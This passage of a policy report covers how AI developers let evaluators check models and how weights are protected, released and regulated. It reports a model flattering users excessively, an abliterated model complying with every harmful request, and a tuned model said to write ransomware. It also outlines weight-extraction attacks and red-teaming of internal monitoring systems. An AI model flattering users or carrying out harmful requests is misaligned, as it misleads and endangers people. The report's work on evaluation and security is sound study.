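Developers can also give evaluators query access, which is black-box access granted for testing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wanted to assess the risk that AI agents used inside AI companies might act against their developers' wishes. The access covered the companies' most capable internal models and included the raw text in which the models reason before they answer.

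Queries can reveal a little about the weights. In one of the first such attacks, researchers reconstructed small models using about 100 queries per weight. At that rate, copying a model with 13 billion weights would take about 1.3 trillion queries, so limiting queries is an effective defence. Stopping someone from training a new model on the replies is harder, and RAND lists such training separately as a way to steal a model's abilities.

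An evaluator who can only ask questions has two larger problems. No set of questions covers everything, so a backdoor can go unnoticed. The evaluator also can't tell whether the model they tested is the one the public uses. The hospital could let an evaluator test a careful, expensive triage model and then give patients a cheaper one.

### Proving which model replied

A zero-knowledge proof can solve the second problem. Such proofs still cost too much to verify how a developer trained a large model, but verifying a single reply takes far less computation. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype called FlashProve, which works in three steps:

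1. The provider publishes a commitment, a small file that fixes which weights it will use without revealing them.
2. For each reply, the provider produces a proof that the committed weights generated it.
3. The user or evaluator checks the proof against the commitment.

Besides keeping the weights secret, such a system must accept every honest proof (completeness) and give a false claim almost no chance of passing (soundness). An evaluator could ask the hospital for proofs during testing. If the replies patients later received came with proofs matching the same commitment, the evaluator's findings would apply to the model those patients were using.

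The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the commitment takes about 39 minutes to make and covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is almost 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds.

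Producing the proofs takes about 72 times as much computation per graphics processor as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. This is a large improvement since February, when *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best methods of this kind as thousands of times slower than running the model normally.

Few providers would pay 72 times as much for every reply, but they could provide proofs for a random sample. If users demanded proofs for 1% of replies, chosen after the replies were sent, the hospital's computing costs would rise by about 70%. A hospital that secretly used a cheaper model for 300 replies would have a 95% chance of being caught (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

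FlashProve isn't ready for that yet. The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove the protocol's completeness, soundness and secrecy, but Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Even a flawless proof would only identify the model, so every proof would still pass if the committed triage model had a backdoor.

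### Evaluators inside the company

Developers can also let outsiders work alongside their staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see that information and publish their conclusions.

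The terms for publishing findings matter as much as access to the system. Two days before the announcement, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) described a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agreement with METR lets the company require some redactions but not veto the conclusions.

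METR published its first report under the new arrangement on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took more than eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data. It took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

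Access to a private document let METR check a public statement by Anthropic in a way that query access alone would not have allowed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of two. In a fuller version, which it kept private but showed to METR, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

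However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Readers can see METR's conclusion but can't check how well the evidence supports it. They have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement only if METR is competent and independent. METR said in its spring report that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. A statement like that does the developer no harm and lets readers know how much they are missing.

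Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is not independent enough, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges wrote before Anthropic published its terms, and the November report shows METR was willing to correct Anthropic in public. The objection about authority still stands, because the access is voluntary and METR can't order Anthropic to change anything. Gyges contrasts this with government regulators, who can check a bank whether or not it agrees.

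Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, believes that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. If a second team could repeat METR's tests and get the same results, readers would depend less on any one evaluator's independence.

Embedded evaluators can also become a security risk. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Knowing about them helps Anthropic, but until it fixes them, anyone who steals METR's notes could learn about them too. The notes stolen from F5 were dangerous because they also described unfixed flaws.

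### Running a model inside secure hardware

A clinic may need to run the triage model on its own server so that patients' descriptions never leave the building. The hospital could allow this without revealing the weights by running the model in an enclave, a protected area of a processor. The clinic can send questions to the model and receive answers, but even the server's administrator can't read the enclave's memory, because the processor encrypts it. This is called confidential computing. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that it was an important next step for protecting weights, although it wasn't ready for production use in mid-2024.

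An enclave can still leak information through a side channel, an observable effect of a computation, such as its timing. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) recovered weights from Intel's SGX enclaves this way. The attacker controls the server's operating system, as a dishonest clinic or cloud company would. They can pause the enclave after every instruction and see which blocks of memory it uses, but not the encrypted contents.

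Neural networks add up weighted inputs and then apply an activation function to the total. To save time, common software uses different code for large and small totals. An attacker who changes the input gradually can observe the exact point at which the enclave switches from one piece of code to another. Suppose a neuron multiplies its input x by a secret weight w and adds a secret number b, and the software is known to switch code when the total reaches 1 and again when it reaches 5. If the attacker observes the switches at x = 2 and x = 4, then:

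2w + b = 1

4w + b = 5

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives w = 2, so b = −3.

Spielman and colleagues tested their attack on a small network with 11 inputs. They recovered every weight in the first layer with an average error below 1%, but only some of the weights in deeper layers. The first layer took about 20 queries per weight, while earlier attacks that relied on a model's answers needed about 100.

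The result doesn't show that anyone can steal a large language model this way. Most of a large model's weights are in deeper layers, and even at 20 queries per weight, stealing a billion weights would take 20 billion queries. But language models use similar activation functions, and Spielman and colleagues found the same weakness in many popular machine-learning libraries. Programmers can remove it by writing functions that use memory the same way for every input, as they already do in encryption software. Intel leaves this to whoever writes the enclave's code, so the hospital can't rely on the processor alone.

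### Weights that users can run but not recover

Secure weight release is an attempt to protect weights without special hardware. The developer publishes an altered version of the weights that gives the same answers as the original but is meant to conceal the original weights. The developer may also make the altered version slower, so that it can sell the fast one.

Developers had backed such schemes with informal arguments until Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, defined what security would mean. They use games, as cryptographers do. In each game, an attacker receives the altered weights and tries to win:

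1. **Weight recovery.** The attacker wins by producing weights that are practically the same as the original ones.
2. **Efficient inference.** The attacker wins by getting the right answer to a random input with less computation than the altered version needs.
3. **Indistinguishability.** The attacker also receives two different original models trained on the same data, and wins by identifying which one the altered version came from.

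A scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible advantage. In the first two games, the advantage is the attacker's chance of winning. In the third, a random guess wins half the time, so the advantage is 2 × |P − ½|, where P is the attacker's chance of winning. This gives 0 for random guessing and 1 for always winning.

Yang and colleagues show that a scheme that fails the first game generally fails the other two, because someone who has recovered the original weights can run them at full speed and compare them with the two candidates. A scheme should therefore at least resist weight recovery.

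They then tested TaylorMLP, a scheme published in 2024 that can make the public version up to eight times slower. It conceals the weights in one type of layer, which adds a secret number b to its input, applies an activation function, and multiplies the result by a secret weight W. Mathematicians can approximate a smooth curve near a point from its height, slope and higher derivatives at that point, a method called a Taylor series. TaylorMLP chooses a point z₀ and publishes numbers of this form instead of b and W:

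Θₙ = W · Act⁽ⁿ⁾(z₀ + b) / n!

Here Act⁽ⁿ⁾ is the nth derivative of the activation function. Each published number combines W and b, so neither can be read off directly. But W multiplies all of them, so dividing one by another cancels W.

For example, suppose the activation function were x³, and let u = z₀ + b. Then Θ₁ = 3Wu² and Θ₂ = 3Wu. If the published values are 60 and 30, then u = 60/30 = 2 and W = 30/(3 × 2) = 5. The attacker also knows z₀, so subtracting it from u gives b. Real activation functions are more complicated, but a computer can solve the equations numerically.

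Yang and colleagues attacked six models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. In each model, they recovered at least 99.7% of the concealed weights to within 1% of their true values. Attacking the largest model took less than ten minutes on an ordinary computer and would have cost $0.22 on a rented one.

One broken scheme doesn't prove that secure weight release is impossible. Yang and colleagues recommend that future schemes be mathematically proven secure and tested against serious attacks before anyone relies on them. Testing first is especially important because a developer can't replace the scheme after publishing the weights. Anyone who downloaded a model protected by TaylorMLP can now recover the original.

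Even an unbreakable scheme would protect the hospital's investment better than it would protect the public. A user could still run the triage model in private and try as many jailbreaks as they liked, or train their own model on its answers.

### RAND's five levels of protection against theft

Every method that keeps the weights private depends on nobody stealing them. RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights, from password guessing to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels according to which attackers each should withstand. Each level includes all the protections of the levels below it.

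| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Login with a second factor, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, approval by several people |
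| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, except those in use by the public service |

The limit on outgoing data at SL4 relies on the weights being large. If hardware let only one megabyte per second leave the system, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy a terabyte, which would give the developer time to notice. The experts disagreed about whether such limits would work without disrupting legitimate use.

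RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. It based the levels on expert judgment, not on tests of how well systems had withstood different attackers, and the experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels are therefore a more reliable guide to protection against ordinary criminals than against intelligence agencies.

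Letting outsiders check a model makes the higher security levels harder to reach, because an embedded evaluator is in effect an insider and SL3 is the first level designed to withstand insiders. Some of the experts insisted that weights can't be secure if more than a few dozen people have access to them, while others considered such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests that restricted software can ease this conflict by letting authorised people work with the weights without being able to copy them easily. Evaluators could use the same software, so a developer that has reached SL3 can admit them at less risk than one that still lets its own researchers download the weights.

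## Rules on who may receive code or weights

A developer that can protect its weights from thieves still has to decide whether to give them away. Model hubs and governments also have some influence over who receives them, but they lose most of it once strangers have copies.

### What a release adds

Arguments about publishing a model usually turn on its marginal risk. The test has four steps:

1. The harm someone can do with a released model depends on what they could use instead.
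2. If something equally useful is already available at a similar cost, withholding the model prevents little harm.
3. The harm to count against a release is therefore the expected harm with it, minus the expected harm without it.
4. The developer should publish if the benefits are larger than that difference.

Pharmacology textbooks already list lethal doses, so disclosing them through a hospital's triage model adds little risk. But if the model has memorised patients' letters, which are available nowhere else, all of the risk from disclosing them is new.

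The result depends on what the release is compared with in the second step. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing it with both existing tools and closed models, and note that most evaluations still don't do this systematically. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, it fine-tuned the model for biological and cyber misuse. The altered model was weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, and at most slightly better than existing open models at biology. The comparison with open models is more informative, because OpenAI could monitor how people used o3 and revoke their access.

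The *International AI Safety Report 2026* objects that small increases in risk can add up even if each release looks acceptable on its own, and Tse and colleagues accept this objection. Suppose every new open model makes some kind of attack 5% more likely than before. Each developer can truthfully call that a small addition, but after 20 releases the attack is 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65 times as likely.

This happens because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Comparing every release with what was available on a fixed date would avoid the problem, but the twentieth developer would be held responsible for the previous nineteen releases as well as its own. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically review the total and adjust their threshold for release. No single developer controls the total, so these reviews would work much better if developers agreed on a common threshold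 or a regulator set one.

### Whether restriction moves the risk elsewhere

Gomes argues that restricting open models can reduce what regulators see more than it reduces the risk. Most countries can't train a leading model, and many can't even host one. Gomes cites a count in which only 30 countries had public cloud regions with the processors AI needs. China and the United States together had 49 such regions, and the rest of the world 52. Without open models, everyone else would depend on a few foreign companies, turn to unapproved tools or buy from suppliers outside Western regulation.

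The evidence for this last step is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools. Both show that people evade restrictions, but neither measures how much harmful use a restriction on weights would prevent, including use by people who would give up if a model were hard to get.

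Gomes objects to restrictions that come without a supervised alternative. If governments also subsidised access to monitored cloud services, more use would stay where auditors could see it. Gomes would prefer to leave weights widely available and build checks into the chips that run them, under an international body similar to the one that inspects nuclear sites. But people would keep using older chips without those checks.

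Companies also make the argument about power. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, quotes a July 2026 letter in which Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and others wrote that competition from open models keeps the gains of AI from being "concentrated in a few hands". Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, so it has a commercial interest in this. Developers of closed models have the opposite interest, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company never advocated a ban. According to SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", which leaves the two sides to disagree about which capabilities are dangerous.

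### How one framework sorts releases

The framework by Tse and colleagues is the joint work of Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety, and Z.AI. It applies only to open models near the frontier in areas where they could do serious harm. To decide whether a release is too risky, a developer weighs four things together:

- where and how people will use the model
- who might misuse it
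- what a well-resourced attacker could make it do
- how well society could withstand the harm

The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish now but acceptable later, for example after companies that make DNA to order start screening for dangerous sequences.

The third item requires testing under worst-case tampering, in which testers with full access alter the model in all the ways an outsider might. The developer should assume that its safeguards won't last, and should repeat the affected tests after any major change to the data, training or tools.

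The amount of testing depends on how the model compares with closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive tests and an outside audit, one at the same level needs standard tests, and one well below them needs only simple checks. The developer then places the release in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions without safeguards | Publish the weights, with documentation and a way to report problems |
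| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with protections by the developer and the hubs | Release in stages, or give access only to approved users or through a service |
| Red | The model crosses a limit for harm, such as help with biological weapons | Suspend or postpone the release |

If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can't in practice move it there. Tse and colleagues write that others would then have to limit the harm, so their limit is lower for open models than for closed ones. Their framework puts the burden of justification on developers that want to publish a frontier model, whereas the UK guidance on public code puts it on teams that want to close their code.

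The framework's main weakness is that developers assess their own models. It gives no numerical thresholds for combining the four considerations, so two developers could place the same model in different zones. Tse and colleagues cite Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 as good practice, but they report neither the model's zone nor any worst-case results. Stokel-Walker reports that in tests by Anthropic, the model complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions had been removed. Developers who follow the framework are supposed to expect this, so what matters is whether GLM-5.3 was safe to release without any safeguards.

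### Who can enforce a rule once copies exist

Developers can restrict who gets a model and how recipients use it in several ways, and governments and model hubs can add their own restrictions. Few of these controls work on a copy that someone has already downloaded.

| Instrument | Who enforces it | What it can still do once copies exist |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | The developer, by going to court | Stop a company that the developer can identify |
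| Identity check before download | The developer or hub | Nothing about copies that approved users pass on |
| Staged release | The developer | Nothing after the last stage |
| Worst-case testing | The developer, or a regulator that requires it | Warn users and inform the next release |
| Takedown | The hub | Make the model harder to find |
| Export control | A government | Punish companies within its reach, and limit the supply of chips |
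| Liability | Courts, when a victim sues | Make an identifiable seller pay |

A licence could forbid people to use the triage model to harm anyone, but a poisoner has no reason to obey it, unlike a company that sells products. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that people who upload altered versions of a model to a hub don't reliably keep the original's restrictions on use. Some developers impose no such restrictions. For example, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets people use the model for any purpose.

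Identity checks no longer control who gets the files once one approved user shares them, but hubs and hosting companies can run their own checks. These checks would matter most for the largest models, because few people own enough processors to run them and many would have to rent. When a small model runs on a user's own laptop, nobody else can check who is using it.

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models to show what a developer gives up by releasing weights. In April 2025, OpenAI found that an update had made its closed model GPT-4o flatter users excessively, and restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

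### Hugging Face's policy on altered models

Hugging Face is one of the few organisations that can still act after a release. According to Stokel-Walker, its content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without safeguards doesn't necessarily break these rules, because someone may have altered it for another purpose. The uploader usually states that purpose, so whether the model is acceptable might depend on the uploader's description.

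According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an entry on a site that tracks companies' terms, Hugging Face can also restrict content case by case, even if the content doesn't clearly break a listed rule. The policy gives no criteria for these decisions.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 with "abliterated for offensive cyber" in its name. "Abliterated" means that someone has removed the model's refusals. On 11 November, the same uploader still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3 to anyone who accepted some conditions. The difference in name may not explain the removal, because Hugging Face was also still hosting a third version, described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", which its creators claimed had written working ransomware. Hugging Face did not explain to Stokel-Walker why it had removed only the first.

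Hugging Face has been similarly uneven in handling models that make sexual deepfakes of real people. When reporters sent it a list of these models, it removed some but not all, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Reviewing every model by hand isn't practical, since the site hosted more than 2.9 million in July 2026, according to AI Forensics, a group that investigates online platforms.

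Takedowns can also move files instead of suppressing them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that when Civitai, another hub, announced that it would ban such models, users organised to download them and upload them again to Hugging Face. Hubs could share the hashes of banned files to block exact copies, but changing a single weight would produce a new hash.

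### Open models and software in EU law

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, but it doesn't forbid anyone to publish weights. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video, though Gomes notes that this test is only indicative. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained to test data filtering fall well below that threshold.

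Developers of these models must normally write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties.

The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models, open or closed, must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from intruders. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but if the weights have been published, withdrawal doesn't remove the copies people already have.

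People who alter a model have duties only if they change it significantly. The guidelines suggest a threshold of one-third of the computation used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation, even if the model was built to resist it. Gomes calls this a blind spot, because the most dangerous changes are too small to reach the threshold. Lowering the threshold would cover more of these changes, but it would also burden every clinic that fine-tunes a model, and anonymous uploaders would probably ignore it.

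The Cyber Resilience Act's rules for open-source software depend on whether someone supplies it commercially. If the hospital gives away its booking program and earns nothing from it, the act doesn't apply. A company that sells a product containing the program is a manufacturer and is responsible for the security of the whole product, including the free parts. Foundations and similar bodies that support open-source projects for commercial use are a separate class called stewards. They need a security policy and must cooperate with regulators, but they don't face fines. Most of the manufacturers' duties, other than reporting attacks, begin in December 2027.

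Europe's new product liability rules make a similar distinction. They cover software in products sold from 9 December 2026, but exempt free and open-source software supplied outside any business. If a company built the hospital's free model into a product and a defect injured a patient, the patient could sue the company. A company that substantially modifies a product can also become liable as its manufacturer. These rules don't help a victim who can't find out who altered or supplied the model.

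### US controls on closed and open models

The US government intervened in the release of AI models several times in 2026, but as of early December it had no general licensing rule for published weights. In the best-known intervention, on 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it couldn't check each user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

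The order was a letter to Anthropic and did not apply to the rest of the industry. According to a blog essay published by the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a question from abroad. The order worked quickly because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled. The next day, Lawfare reports, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 and advertised that any company could download the model and run it on its own hardware. A letter to Z.AI could not have disabled copies that companies had already downloaded.

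In January 2025, the Biden administration announced export controls on the weights of the most advanced models. The rule excluded all open-weight models, as well as closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, a summary by the law firm King & Spalding. The Trump administration moved to rescind the rule that May.

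The June 2026 executive order on AI asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the resulting framework also exempts open-weight models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that the government might review them later if their abilities improve sharply. Both reports rely on people familiar with the plan because, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House hasn't published the framework.

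The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. If so, the government has more control over closed models, which their developers can still withdraw, than over open models, which nobody can withdraw. One reason is that the best closed models are more capable than the best open ones. Another is that Chinese developers were never likely to cooperate voluntarily, as a lobbyist told Axios.

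US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese developers in July, after the White House accused one of them, Moonshot AI, of training its models on the answers of American ones, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). The accusation concerns the theft of technology, not the danger of open weights. By mid-October, the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its trade blacklist over the accusation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Uren also cites reports that China was considering export controls on new open models.

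Controls on chips are easier to enforce than controls on code or weights because chips can't be downloaded. In November, the Commerce Department announced new restrictions on sales of AI chips to third-party data centres abroad, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). A shortage of chips makes large models harder to run, whether open or closed, but does little to restrict models small enough for ordinary computers.

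A US law requiring a licence to publish weights might also face a constitutional challenge. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way.

### When governments demand source code

A government can also be the untrusted party. If it makes foreign companies hand over their source code before they can sell a product, it could search the code for flaws or pass it to local competitors. Some trade agreements forbid this. Under the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020, no member may demand access to the source code of another member's company, or to algorithms expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, selling or using its software. The CPTPP, a trade agreement among countries mostly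 around the Pacific, has a similar ban, but it covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure.

Both agreements have exceptions. The North American agreement lets a regulator or court obtain source code for a specific investigation, inspection or legal case, provided the regulator or court protects the code from leaks. The CPTPP allows companies to agree to share code in a commercial contract, and allows governments to require changes to code so that it complies with the law. Neither clause applies to government purchasing, so even between members, such a clause would not have prevented a review like the one of ArcSight, which HPE accepted in order to sell to Russia's public sector.

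Under the North American clause, a member that demanded the source code of every foreign triage system before it went on sale would probably break the agreement. It could still demand one system's code after a patient was harmed. Routine checks before a sale are harder to classify because it is unclear how specific an inspection has to be to be allowed. In 2023, the United States withdrew its support for a similar clause in World Trade Organization talks, partly to leave room for new regulation of technology.

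Neither agreement mentions model weights, and lawyers could argue over whether weights are an algorithm expressed in source code. A regulator could avoid that argument by asking to query the model and test its answers, which doesn't require access to the code or the weights.
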